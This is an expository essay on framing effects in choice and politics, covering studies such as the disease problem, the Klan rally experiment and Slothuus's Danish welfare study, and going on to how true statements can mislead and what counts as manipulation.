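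A speaker's choice of wording can leak an opinion as well as a comparison. In a 1989 study, participants playing supervisors gave more money to a research team when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie instead asked participants to report a team's record to a manager, describing the team as either brilliant or hopeless but keeping the success rate the same. Participants were much more likely to mention successes if the team was brilliant. A manager who hears about the successes therefore has some reason to think that the speaker rates the team highly, which could be a good reason to fund it.

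Leakage explains much less about the disease problem, because the same label applies to both programmes. Even if "saved" signals approval, it seems to signal as much approval of the gamble as of the sure programme. Sher and McKenzie asked people which programme they preferred and then let them describe both in their own way. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So a speaker's description of the sure programme gives some evidence of which programme they prefer. But whichever programme they preferred, people tended to describe the gamble's good outcome as 600 people saved and its bad outcome as 600 dead, whereas the disease problem uses the same terms for both outcomes. Nobody has shown that a speaker who uses "saved" throughout is hinting at the sure programme.

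Quattrone and Tversky's economic programmes raise the same difficulty. People saw either unemployment figures for both programmes or employment figures for both, so it is unclear what they could have learned from the label about programme K that didn't also apply to programme J. Leakage is a good defence of people who prefer beef labelled 75% lean, but so far it does little to justify switching programmes in the disease problem.

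### Agamemnon's daughter

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez offers a bolder defense of framing effects. He thinks a person can rationally value an outcome differently under two descriptions even if she knows that both describe the same outcome and has learned nothing from the wording.

In his example, taken from Greek tragedy, Agamemnon's fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He can see the killing as following Artemis's will or as murdering his daughter. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and his people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. If that act is counted as a single option, he ranks it both above and below failing his ships and his people.

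Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon is not confused, because each description of the killing brings out a real reason, and Agamemnon would understand his situation less well if he could see the killing in only one way. Bermúdez considers the ability to move between such perspectives an important part of being rational.

His critics have replied that if Agamemnon knows that obeying Artemis is murdering his daughter, then whatever makes the murder terrible makes the obedience terrible too, and he cannot reasonably value one while setting the other aside. Others think Agamemnon has only preferences that hold when all else is equal. All else being equal, he would rather obey Artemis than fail his people, and would rather fail his people than kill his child. These preferences are consistent, and they don't amount to an overall ranking because other things are far from equal. On this view, Agamemnon is torn,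 which is the convincing part of the example, but he doesn't rank one act in two places. He still has to decide what to do, as he does in the play.

Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that Bermúdez hardly discusses whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent. If they aren't, the experiments support no conclusion about rationality either way.

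Someone who accepts the Agamemnon example might still hesitate to apply it to percentages. Kühberger doubts that anyone could easily defend different preferences about a project with a 70% chance of success and one with a 30% chance of failure. Agamemnon's two descriptions point to different features of the act, a divine command and a family tie, while the two percentages seem to point to only one. Bermúdez does not use his theory to explain simple choices like the disease problem. However, Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks that rational framing may extend to many of the classic experiments, because moral reasons could lie behind the changed judgments. Perhaps "saved" makes people want to guarantee that somebody lives, while "die" makes them unwilling to accept certain deaths. Both aims are respectable, but both are equally available under either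 wording, so the word alone looks like a bad reason for switching from one to the other.

### When neither option is better

A more modest defence is that people may not always have a preference between the options. The third step of the original argument assumes that one option is better for the chooser, so she must have made at least one mistake if she picks different options under different wordings. McKenzie and colleagues reply that people's values are often too imprecise, or conflict too much, to rank every pair of options.

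The resident who scored the congestion charge +3 for clean air and −4 for fairness is an example. If her weights add up to 1, she supports the charge when clean air has a weight above 4/7, or about 0.57. If her values only narrow that weight to between 0.5 and 0.6, her total could be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.2, so her values don't determine whether she supports the charge.

She is not exactly indifferent, because then any small improvement to the charge would win her over. Raising the clean-air score to 3.1 only shifts the range to between −0.45 and +0.26, which still includes zero, so she still has no answer. If she supports the charge under one wording and opposes it under another, neither choice is worse by her own standards.

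The defence shows only that each choice is permissible. It doesn't give a reason for switching between them, and a person who lets wording decide such cases can lose out over a series of them. McKenzie and colleagues concede this. In the earlier experiment with a sure gain of $240 and a sure loss of $750, each of the popular choices was defensible, but together they left people $10 worse off than the opposite pair. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such traps are common outside the laboratory. They may be right, but someone who sets prices or drafts ballot questions could build one on purpose.

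They also dispute Kahneman's claim that people who show framing effects wish they didn't. He and Tversky reported no figures for this. In an experiment that McKenzie and colleagues have yet to publish in full, participants considered a doctor who could say either that a treatment cured 80% of patients or that 20% remained sick. A pie chart showed that the two statements were equivalent. Just over half of participants still thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. Arguments for and against this view made no significant difference to their answers.

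In a similar experiment, participants answered both versions of the disease problem, and about 20% showed a framing effect. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those participants rated responding differently to the two versions at 1.3, while the rest rated it at 0.1. So people who switch don't seem to regard it as a mistake. This is weak evidence that they are right, because people who have just been inconsistent have a motive to call it reasonable, and the analysis left out the 47% of participants who failed a comprehension question.

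### What a listener may infer

A speaker's wording often depends on things like what is normal, what has changed or what the speaker thinks, so a listener may reasonably treat it as a clue to them. If the official in the invented city says that 80% of central traffic would stay, a resident might suspect that the official had hoped for a bigger cut. But the official's next sentence, that the city should adopt the charge, is much better evidence of what he thinks.

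Caamaño-Alegre (2021), in *On glasses half full or half empty*, analyses the hint as a default implicature, which listeners infer from how people normally use a phrase, although the speaker hasn't stated it. Speakers can also withdraw the hint without contradicting themselves, as in "The glass is half empty, but it was never full." Caamaño-Alegre uses this to explain why the framing effect disappears in some experiments when people also see the other description. Druckman's counter-frames may have worked partly this way, because someone who has heard both wordings can no longer infer much from either.

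The inference fails when speakers choose their words for some other reason. In a framing experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information about the treatment or the beef. A participant who reads something into it draws a false conclusion using a method that works well in conversation. Her mistake has no consequences for her, and it is little evidence of how she would manage at a real doctor's surgery.

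The problem is more serious when the speaker wants something. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants had to persuade a listener to choose one of the two programmes in the disease problem. They were more likely to use the "saved" wording when promoting the sure programme, so ordinary people have some idea of which wording works. Leong and Lim (2018) found that speakers in a cooperative setting chose informative frames. An advertiser has no such incentive to be informative, and will describe beef as lean whether it is leaner or fattier than usual.

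The earlier calculation can include this suspicion. Suppose a patient thinks a new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the standard one. Candid doctors give the survival rate for 70% of the better treatments and 30% of the worse ones, and otherwise give the mortality rate. Promoters always give the survival rate. A patient who hears the survival rate from a candid doctor should raise her probability that the treatment is better to 0.7, and one who hears it from a promoter should stay at 0.5. If she can't tell them apart and thinks half of all speakers are promoters, she should raise it to about 0.57 (0.85 divided by 0.85 + 0.65). A promoter benefits when she mistakes him for a candid doctor and raises it to 0.7.

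In this example, only candid doctors mention the mortality rate, so a patient who hears it should lower her probability that the treatment is better to 0.3, however many promoters there are. Instead of guessing, she can also ask how many patients survive on the standard treatment. Once she knows that, she has nothing more to learn about it from the doctor's choice of words.

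## Emphasis framing, or a change in which considerations count

So far the official has kept the facts and changed his words. He can also leave every figure as it is and talk mostly about clean air, or mostly about who pays. Political scientists often describe what this does to listeners with the expectancy-value model, which Dennis Chong and Druckman apply to framing in *Framing Theory* (2007). It is the weighted sum used earlier for the congestion charge, extended to any number of considerations, each with a score v and a weight w:

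attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights add up to 1, so a consideration can gain weight only if others lose it.

Another resident might score the charge +4 for clean air and −3 for its cost to poor drivers. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, her attitude is 2.8 − 0.9 = +1.9, and she supports the charge. With the weights reversed and the facts unchanged, her attitude is 1.2 − 2.1 = −0.9, and she opposes it.

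She is a supporter only if her weight on clean air is above 3/7, or about 0.43. A speech about fairness that lowers that weight by 0.1 would leave her a supporter if she started at 0.7, but make her an opponent if she started at 0.5. The same frame can therefore reverse one person's conclusion and barely affect her neighbour's, even if it shifts their weights equally.

The model also shows why emphasis framing is hard to study. Suppose the resident keeps her original weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but a newspaper convinces her that the charge wouldn't make the air any cleaner. Her clean-air score falls from +4 to 0, and her attitude is −0.9, the same as when the weights were reversed. A pollster who asks only whether she supports the charge can't tell whether her weights or her beliefs changed.

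The distinction between giving people information and changing how they weigh it is even less clear when a consideration is new to them. Suppose the resident who opposes the charge at −0.9 hears for the first time that it would speed up ambulances. She scores this +5 and gives it a weight of 0.2, which leaves 0.8 to share between clean air and cost. If she shares it in the old proportions, her attitude becomes 0.8 × (−0.9) + 0.2 × 5 = +0.28, and she now supports the charge. She has learned something, but she also gives less weight to clean air and cost than she did before.

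### The rally experiment

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports the best-known experiment on emphasis framing. Participants watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free-speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. A second experiment presented the frames through a simulated electronic news service and got the same result.

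The researchers also wanted to know why the stories had this effect. One possibility was accessibility, or how easily an idea comes to mind. Viewers of the public-order story might simply have been thinking about disorder when they answered. Another possibility was importance. The two groups of viewers might both have thought of free speech and public order but given them different weight.

Psychologists usually measure accessibility by timing people's responses, assuming that a slow answer means the idea was hard to retrieve. Scheufele (2000), in *Agenda-Setting, Priming, and Framing Revisited*, reports that Nelson and colleagues did this and found that the framing did not change how accessible the two concepts were relative to each other. It did change how important people thought public order was. Scheufele adds that judged importance accounted for much of the framing effect in their statistical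 model, while accessibility accounted for only a small part.

This result strongly influenced how political scientists think about framing, partly because it is flattering to respondents. Someone who decides that public order matters more in this case than she had supposed may be thinking quite hard, whether or not she has good reason to give it more weight, while someone who answers according to whatever came to mind last is not thinking much.

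Everyone in the first experiment saw one of the two stories, so the comparison can't show whether the free-speech story made people more tolerant, the public-order story made them less so, or both. The null result for response times may mean that the stories didn't affect accessibility, or that the timing task was too crude to detect an effect.

### Five accounts of the mechanism

Researchers have proposed other explanations besides accessibility and importance. The easiest way to tell these others apart is to ask what the clean-air speech would have changed in a resident who has just heard it.

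| Account | What has changed in the resident |
|---|---|
| Availability | She has a consideration that was not in her memory before, such as a link between traffic and asthma. |
| Accessibility | She already knew that traffic pollutes the air, and it now comes to mind when someone asks about the charge. |
| Applicability | She had thought of the charge as a tax question, and she now sees that clean air bears on it. |
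| Importance | She had already thought of clean air and considered it relevant, and she now counts it for more. |
| Persuasion | She has changed her mind about a fact, such as how far traffic would fall. |

*Framing Theory* treats several of these as stages. A consideration has to be stored in memory before it can come to mind, and has to come to mind before anyone can judge whether it applies. Chong and Druckman think people make that judgment deliberately only when something motivates them to, such as hearing opposing arguments. Otherwise they may rely on whatever is accessible.

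Accessibility is an appealing explanation because it fits Zaller and Feldman's theory that survey respondents average over whatever is on their minds, and because researchers already used it to explain two related effects of the news. Agenda-setting is people's tendency to think an issue is important because the media cover it a lot. Priming is their tendency to judge politicians by the issues that recent coverage has brought to mind. Scheufele argues that framing instead depends on attribution, the process by which people work out what caused an event and who is responsible for it. A news report that blames poverty on the economy and one that blames it on the poor mention the same issue equally often, so how often people hear about an issue can't explain why the reports would have different effects.

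The evidence is mostly against accessibility. Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, notes that scholars have suggested it more often than they have tested it, and that those who tested it, including Nelson and colleagues, found no support. Chong and Druckman later revived the idea for some listeners, but they didn't test it directly.

Applicability and importance are harder to separate. In the expectancy-value model, a consideration that doesn't apply has a weight of zero, so learning that clean air is relevant raises its weight above zero. Nelson and colleagues themselves describe frames as giving considerations "greater apparent relevance to the issue". Both changes will look the same in questionnaire ratings of how important clean air is.

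The sharpest dispute is over how framing differs from persuasion. Thomas Nelson and Elaine Willey wanted to keep the word "framing" for messages that reinterpret information people already have. They asked how a message that works by supplying new facts would differ from ordinary persuasion. Slothuus replies that this definition confuses what a speaker does with what happens in a listener. For example, two people might watch the public-order story about the Klan. One has often worried about violence at rallies and now gives that worry more weight. The other has never thought of a rally as a threat and picks up a new reason to oppose it. It would be odd to say that only the first viewer saw a frame, since both saw the same story.

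### Telling weight change from belief change

Slothuus tested both routes in Denmark in 2004. His participants were students at folk high schools, which offer courses without degrees, mostly to people in their early twenties. The issue was a government bill to cut welfare benefits after six months. Participants first gave their opinion of such cuts. Five to 14 days later, 328 people, some of whom had missed the first session, read a newspaper article and then gave their opinion.

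One group read an article headlined "More people to be forced into jobs", in which the employment minister argued that welfare should leave people with a reason to work. Another read "New bill creates more poverty", in which the head of an association of social services managers argued that the cuts would only make poor people poorer. A control group read about terrorist financing. Both welfare articles gave the same description of the bill and the same estimates of what families and single people would lose, and both summarised the other side's argument. Editors at the newspaper *Politiken* helped make them look real.

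On a scale from 0 (against the bill) to 1 (in favour), average opinion was 0.55 among readers of the jobs article, 0.36 among readers of the poverty article and 0.44 in the control group. Each article moved opinion in the expected direction, and the averages for the two groups of readers fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. Among people who had also answered in the first session, the average rose from 0.44 to 0.54 for readers of the jobs article and fell from 0.43 to 0.38 for readers of the poverty article, while the control group hardly changed.

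Slothuus then looked for signs of each mechanism. To measure importance, he asked how much various considerations should count in the debate. Readers of the jobs article gave the incentive to work more importance than readers of the poverty article did (0.78 and 0.70). They also gave more importance to keeping the cost of welfare low (0.41 and 0.35) and slightly less to the principle that nobody should be poor (0.86 and 0.91). To measure beliefs, he asked why people end up on welfare. Readers of the jobs article were more inclined to blame the recipients (0.46 and 0.39), but the two groups did not clearly differ in how much they blamed outside causes such as the economy or bad luck.

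This looks like evidence that emphasis framing works in both ways at once. When Slothuus controlled for all these ratings, the difference between the two articles fell from 0.19 to 0.11. The ratings therefore accounted for at most about two-fifths of the effect, and something he didn't measure accounted for the rest.

He also used a less direct test, based on who changes their mind. In Zaller's theory, a message persuades people only if they take it in and then accept it. People who pay little attention to politics often fail to take it in, and those who pay a lot know enough to reject it, so persuasion should work best on the people in between. A change in importance requires only that people understand the frame and already hold some considerations to reweigh, and the best informed meet both conditions.

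Slothuus sorted participants by their answers to six political knowledge questions. The difference between the articles was 0.31 among the moderately informed, 0.16 among the best informed and a statistically insignificant 0.11 among the least informed. Beliefs about welfare recipients seemed to account for part of the effect only among the moderately informed, while judged importance seemed to do so among both the moderately and the best informed. He had predicted this pattern. A similar comparison suggested that the articles affected people with moderate views about equality but not those with strong views.

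The groups were small, however, with only 49 people in the least informed. The effect was 0.10 among people with strong views about equality, which was not statistically significant, and 0.20 among those with moderate views, which was. With 67 people in one group and 92 in the other, the difference between these effects could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that strong values protect people from framing.

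The other problems affect nearly all research of this kind. Slothuus measured importance and beliefs only after people had read the articles, as he acknowledges, so he could compare the groups but couldn't measure how any individual changed. More seriously, he randomized the articles but not the importance ratings. Someone whose opinion of the bill had shifted for an unrelated reason might have said that work incentives were important because that justified her new opinion. The statistical model would wrongly count this as importance changing her opinion.

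The questions may not have separated weights from beliefs. To measure beliefs, Slothuus listed explanations for why people receive welfare and asked how important each one was, from "not at all important" to "very important". The question is about a belief, but people answer it by assigning a weight. One explanation was that benefits are so generous that people have no incentive to find work, which is nearly the same as the incentive consideration in the other list. If the two measures overlap this much, it isn't surprising that both moved.

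A better experiment would test what participants know before showing them the frame. If they can all already repeat both sides' arguments and figures, a frame that still changes their opinions probably does so without teaching them anything. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson used similar reasoning to argue that well-informed people should be at least as open to framing as everyone else, because they remember more considerations that they can reweigh. But knowledgeable people also tend to have firmer opinions, so an experimenter who finds no effect among them won't know whether emphasis doesn't work or these people had already made up their minds.

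### When people hear both sides

In the experiments described so far, one frame dominated what each person read or saw. Politics consists largely of argument between opposing sides, so a citizen who hears about free speech from one side will soon hear about public order from the other. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault thought that studying one frame at a time had given political scientists too low an opinion of the public. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, they wrote that by 2004 scholars widely agreed that framing could move large numbers of citizens from one side of an issue to the other.

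They tested this in surveys by giving some respondents both frames in the same question. One question was about government spending on the poor, framed as a chance for people to get ahead or as a cause of higher taxes. Another was about a rally by an extremist group, framed in terms of free speech or public safety. Respondents given only one frame tended to follow it, including some whose general principles favored the other side. Those given both were more likely to take the side that fitted their principles.

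The congestion charge shows why the two-frame result is informative. Suppose two residents, Anna and Ben, both score the charge +4 for clean air and −3 for cost. Without hearing a speech, Anna would give clean air a weight of 0.7 and cost a weight of 0.3, and Ben would do the reverse. After a speech about clean air alone, both use Anna's weights and support the charge at +1.9. After a speech about fairness alone, both use Ben's weights and oppose it at −0.9.

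If Anna and Ben hear both speeches, at least two things could happen. Each might return to his or her own weights, which would put Anna at +1.9 and Ben at −0.9. Or the two speeches might have equal influence on each of them, giving both people weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and an attitude of +0.5. The average is +0.5 in either case. A poll that reported only the average would show that the two frames had cancelled out, but not whether people had consulted their own values or had merely been moved to the middle. Sniderman and Theriault could tell the difference because they compared people's answers with their principles.

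Druckman's finding that a counter-frame largely removes equivalency framing effects is similar, but probably has a different explanation. People who see "200 saved" beside "400 die" can tell that both describe the same outcome, whereas someone who hears about free speech and then about public order still has to choose between them.

In Sniderman and Theriault's surveys, both sides had a respectable argument. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman examined what happens when one argument is better than the other, or when people hear one more often. They asked adults and college students about a plan to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally.

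They first had other people rate how persuasive possible arguments were. For the urban growth plan, preserving open space was a strong argument in favour, and economic cost was a strong one against. Appeals to a sense of community, or to doubts about voters' competence to decide, were weak. The main experiment then used different combinations of strong and weak frames, sometimes repeating a frame.

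When frames competed, a strong one usually influenced opinion more than a weak one, even if people saw the weak one more often. Two strong opposing frames tended to offset each other, leaving opinion somewhere in between. A weak frame set against a strong one could push people further towards the strong side, perhaps because it made them notice how poor the opposing case was.

Repetition did help with people who knew little about politics. Slothuus points out that his least informed readers may have seen the frame in one article without taking it in, and that the least knowledgeable participants in Chong and Druckman's experiment did respond once they had met a frame repeatedly. A campaign that repeats a good slogan may therefore gain little among people who follow the news and a fair amount among people who don't.

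"Strong" here means only that people find an argument persuasive. Chong and Druckman warn that a strong frame can rest on exaggeration or prejudice, so the stronger frame can win a debate without offering the better reason. Explaining a frame's success by its strength is also somewhat circular when strength means that people said it would succeed. Having separate people rate the frames reduces this circularity but still doesn't explain what makes a frame strong.

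A frame's effect may depend partly on who uses it. In *Who Said What?*, Hartman and Weber (2009) concluded that it matters whether the source of a frame and the listener share an identity. Their hypotheses received only mixed support in an experiment that presented competing frames at the same time. People may rely less on the speaker when they can compare two arguments directly.

In a later study, Chong and Druckman found that when opposing messages arrived weeks apart, people often gave too much weight to the most recent one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Presenting both sides in one survey question can therefore overstate how much competing messages offset each other. In a real campaign, the side that speaks last before the vote may have an advantage that it would not have if people heard both sides together.

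### How large the effects are

The gap between Slothuus's two articles converts to roughly d = 0.59, on the measure used above for equivalency framing. This is almost the same as the 0.60 that the Many Labs teams found for the disease problem. It is somewhat larger than Piñon and Gambara's average for risky-choice framing and more than twice their average for attribute framing.

That comparison overstates what a single speaker can do, although it is fair in one respect, because the disease problem also compares two opposing versions. Compared with the control group, the jobs article had an effect of about 0.35 and the poverty article one of about 0.26. An official who gives the clean-air speech to residents who have heard nothing else can hope for an effect of roughly that size. The full 0.59 is the difference between his audience and one that heard only his opponent. The poverty article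 may also have been at a disadvantage, because the question every participant answered described the cuts as a way of giving people a greater incentive to find a job, though Slothuus thinks this made little difference.

One experiment on young, mostly left-wing Danes can't show how large emphasis effects usually are. The broadest evidence comes from Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner's meta-analysis *Real, but Limited* (2022), which pooled 138 experiments on framing in politics. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, consistent with the Danish figures. Effects were negligible on behaviour and small in experiments with competing frames.

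Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that citizens are more competent than some scholars have supposed. The result for competing frames supports this, since it suggests that Sniderman and Theriault's findings were not peculiar to their two questions. The result for behaviour is harder to interpret. People may resist frames when they have to act, or one news story may not be enough to get anybody to sign a petition, whatever the story contains.

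Effects of similar size also would not show that emphasis framing and equivalency framing work in the same way. If two descriptions are equivalent, a shift of half a standard deviation between them is a problem for rational choice theory. A shift of the same size between readers of the jobs article and readers of the poverty article could come from reasonable people responding to different consequences of a bill.

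### Is it only different content?

Some researchers think this last point undermines the whole idea of emphasis framing. In *The End of Framing as We Know It* (2016), Michael Cacciatore, Dietram Scheufele and Shanto Iyengar argued that their colleagues should turn from emphasis framing back to equivalency framing. To show that the presentation of a message has an effect, they argued, an experimenter has to hold its content constant. Emphasis experiments change the content, because a story about free speech and a story about public order will normally quote different people and report different facts. If the audiences then disagree, the cause may be what they learned, and psychologists already call that kind of effect persuasion.

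They also complained that a term covering any difference between two messages is too broad to explain any of them. Scheufele had made a related argument in 2000, objecting to treating framing as a branch of agenda-setting. He thought that if stressing one part of an issue just makes that part easier to recall, researchers should study it as salience, and that framing would need a mechanism of its own.

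The criticism applies even to the Danish experiment, although Slothuus took more care than most to keep the facts the same. Both of his articles contain the details of the bill and a summary of each side's case. But in the jobs article, the minister also says that some people flatly refuse to take a job. In the poverty article, the social services leader says that most recipients are highly motivated but lack the qualifications that employers want. These are conflicting factual claims. If readers believe the minister, they have good reason to blame recipients more, which is one of the changes Slothuus found. His evidence that framing changes beliefs is therefore also evidence that his frames contained information.

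One reply on behalf of emphasis framing comes from Slothuus, who doesn't deny that frames carry content. He treats a frame as something a speaker does and leaves the question of how it works to experiments, so a frame that changes beliefs is still a frame. This is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that framing is a distinct psychological process. Slothuus himself wonders whether it blurs the line between a frame and an argument.

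A common reply is that politicians rarely just restate a number. That makes emphasis worth studying, but it gives no reason to think that the existing experiments isolate it.

A better reply is that equivalency framing doesn't provide the clean comparison that the critics want. Sher and McKenzie's work on information leakage shows that listeners can learn something even from a speaker's choice between "half full" and "half empty". If so, it may be hard to find two messages that have the same content for every listener, and emphasis experiments differ from equivalency experiments in how much the content varies. That difference is still large. A listener can infer from "75% lean" that the beef is leaner than usual, but nobody could infer from a report about free speech what had happened between the police and the crowd.

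Experimenters can respond most usefully by specifying what they changed. *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* assumes that meaning can be framed in different units of text, and changing only a headline leaves far fewer possible explanations for a result than writing two different articles. In the invented city, an experimenter would give every resident both figures, the 20% cut in traffic and the $5 a day for one low-income commuter in ten, check that they remember them, and then vary only which figure the headline stresses. If the two groups' views still differed, different information would be a poor explanation.

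In *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, an unpublished 2018 paper, Thomas Leeper and Slothuus also tried to separate the effect of emphasis from that of information. They concluded that information changes opinions and that emphasis alone has little effect. If that holds up, the official would gain more from leaving out the commuters than from talking about the air.

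## When a change of emphasis justifies a change of mind

Emphasis framing can turn a listener against a Ku Klux Klan rally without making her inconsistent. Druckman argues that she can explain the change by saying she came to care more about safety than about free speech. That kind of explanation does not work for an equivalency framing effect. He writes that it would be nonsensical to say a voter had come to care more about avoiding 5% unemployment than about ensuring 95% employment.

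Consistency is a weak requirement, though. Suppose a resident of the invented city hears only the clean-air speech and supports the congestion charge. She would support it under any equivalent description of what she heard, so her preference satisfies invariance. But she doesn't know that some poor commuters would pay $5 a day, because the official chose not to mention them. Invariance requires only that she respond the same way to the same information, however poor or incomplete that information is.

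Druckman sees the gap and adds a second requirement for competent citizens, that their preferences not be the product of manipulation by elites. He lists three definitions of manipulation from other political scientists. A speaker manipulates people if he gives them incorrect or biased information, if they end up with different preferences from those they would have with the best available information, or if he gets them to act against their interests. He objects that each definition requires somebody to establish what is unbiased, what people would otherwise have preferred or what their interests are.

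Druckman looks at how frames change people's opinions. If frames worked automatically, people would have almost no defence against whoever chose the frame. But Nelson and colleagues found that people seem to judge the importance of the consideration a frame emphasises, and Druckman takes this as a sign that people mostly use frames competently.

Druckman's own experiment on the Klan rally supports the same conclusion. Participants read an article from either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, that framed the rally as a matter of free speech or public safety. On a seven-point scale, tolerance averaged 4.22 after the *Times* article on free speech and 2.56 after the one on safety. After the *Enquirer* articles, the averages were almost identical, at 3.29 and 3.35. With only 17 or 18 people in each group, the evidence that the source mattered was borderline. Druckman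 also cites a study by Gross of articles about the 1992 Los Angeles riots, in which unprejudiced readers rejected a frame that blamed individuals and became more liberal than before.

These results show that listeners are selective, but not that they choose well. A prejudiced reader might reject the opposite frame just as firmly, and a trusted newspaper that leaves something out will mislead more people than a distrusted tabloid. Druckman raises a similar worry about party labels. When he named the programmes in the disease problem after political parties, 59% of those who read the "die" version chose the sure programme if it carried their own party's name, compared with 24% when it was called "Program A". The wording influenced them less, but he wonders whether one form of incompetence had replaced another.

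### What the listener already knew

Whether a frame gives someone a good reason to change her mind depends largely on what she knew before she heard it. Suppose an opponent of the charge tells residents that one low-income commuter in ten would pay $5 a day. If this is true and new to a supporter who cares about the burden on the poor, she has a reason to think less of the charge, and if she only narrowly supported it, she may have reason to oppose it. Her reason is no weaker because the opponent wanted to change her mind. But she should hold her new view provisionally, because she has heard only one new fact from one side and hasn't asked what the other side would say.

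Her neighbour read about the commuters in spring and had forgotten them by autumn. The speech tells him nothing new, but he too has good reason to reconsider, because his support had rested on only some of his own views.

Selective reminders can still make a judgment worse. Suppose he had also forgotten that the city would spend the money on cheaper buses. Say that clean air counts +2 for him, the commuters −3 and the buses +2. His total is +2 if he forgets both facts and +1 if he remembers both, so he supports the charge either way. If a speech reminds him only of the commuters, his total falls to −1, and he opposes a charge that he would support if he remembered everything.

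Suppose a resident knew about the $5, thought it over and decided that cleaner air was worth it. Hearing it again is no reason to change her mind, because repeating a fact doesn't make it more important. But repetition can justify a change of mind if it makes the fact more credible or helps her understand it. If she had doubted the figure, a second independent source makes it more credible. Or she may have registered "5 dollars" without appreciating what it means to a cleaner who pays it 250 times a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new. She can check herself by asking what she had previously failed to appreciate. If she can't say, and an equally vivid speech about asthma would change her mind back, her opinion depends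 on how much each side gets to speak.

The rally experiment probably belongs here, since most viewers must have known already that Americans value free speech and that Klan rallies can turn violent. This makes its best-known result less flattering than it appears. If the public-order story had only reminded viewers of a safety concern they had overlooked, they would have had a straightforward reason to answer differently. Viewers who already had both considerations in mind needed some further reason to give safety more weight. They may well have had one, but we can't tell from their ratings of importance.

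Other frames stress something that should not count at all. An opponent of the charge might truthfully point out that its main sponsor is an immigrant. A resident who turns against the charge because of this has learned a true fact and has not contradicted herself, but she has no good reason for her new view. Irrelevance can be harder to establish in other cases. If the sponsor owned a bus company, that would not be evidence about traffic either, but it would be a good reason to check his figures.

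### How true statements mislead

A frame can also produce a false belief without containing a false sentence. The philosopher Paul Grice's general account of conversation explains how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he started from the observation that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree, so each person can expect the other to contribute what the exchange requires. One of his more specific maxims is that a speaker should be as informative as required, and another is that a speaker should be no more informative than that.

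Suppose a resident asks the official what the charge would do, and he talks only about clean air. She can reason that he knows the plan and that a serious cost to poor commuters would be worth mentioning, so there probably isn't one. The maxim against saying too much makes the omission hard to notice. Nobody can list every effect of a policy, so even a helpful speaker leaves out most of them, and listeners normally assume the rest are minor.

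How much she can infer from an official's silence about a serious cost depends on how likely he would be to mention one. If she first thinks there is a 50% chance of such a cost, and a candid official would mention it nine times out of ten, his silence should lower her estimate to about 9% (0.05 divided by 0.05 + 0.50). If the official would never mention it, his silence gives her no reason to change her estimate. Reboul describes this kind of underinforming as a way to communicate something false without being caught lying.

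People can also mislead by answering with a well-chosen truth, which negotiation researchers call paltering. The Independent gives an example from one of them, Todd Rogers of the Harvard Kennedy School. A buyer says he presumes a used car's engine runs well. A seller who knows of engine trouble and says nothing is lying by omission, in Rogers's terms. A seller who knows the car has been to the shop twice in the past month, but replies that he drove it yesterday in bitter cold and it ran well, is paltering. The official would be paltering if a resident asked whether the charge would hurt poor people and he replied that poor families live on the most polluted streets.

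Philosophers disagree about whether misleading someone is better than lying to them. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that it isn't, other things being equal, and that someone who feels a need to deceive might as well lie, except in certain special contexts. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts her view with that of Seana Valentine Shiffrin, who thinks lying is distinctively wrong. Sam Berstler also thinks misleading has a moral advantage, because liars, unlike people who merely mislead, treat the other members of their linguistic community unfairly. Viebahn replies that some lies are not unfair in this way, and that fairness is not the only morally relevant difference.

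People who are misled seem to agree with Saul. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reports that participants in research by Rogers and his colleagues rated a negotiator who paltered as just as unethical or untrustworthy as one who lied outright, although people who palter think it less wrong. Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, also sees no moral basis for the distinction between lying and misleading when people use truths to induce false beliefs, but he thinks evidence about how people draw the distinction is irrelevant to whether they have good reasons to draw it.

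This dispute is about how much to blame the official. The resident's belief that the poor would lose nothing is equally false, and supports her conclusion equally badly, whether he stated it or let her infer it. The practical difference for her is that if he only let her infer it, she can still ask him directly whether any poor commuters would pay. He would then have to tell her, lie or visibly avoid the question.

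### Manipulation without a false belief

A resident might know every relevant fact about the charge and still let a speaker fix her attention on the wrong one. Some philosophers count this as manipulation. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions violate the norms that govern them. Her attention falls short if she focuses too much on something less relevant to her choice, just as a belief falls short if it is false.

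The disagreement is over who decides what is less relevant. Three officials might give identical clean-air speeches. One thinks air quality matters most. Another privately thinks the burden on poor commuters matters more and hopes nobody will dwell on it. The third has no opinion and chose clean air because it polled well.

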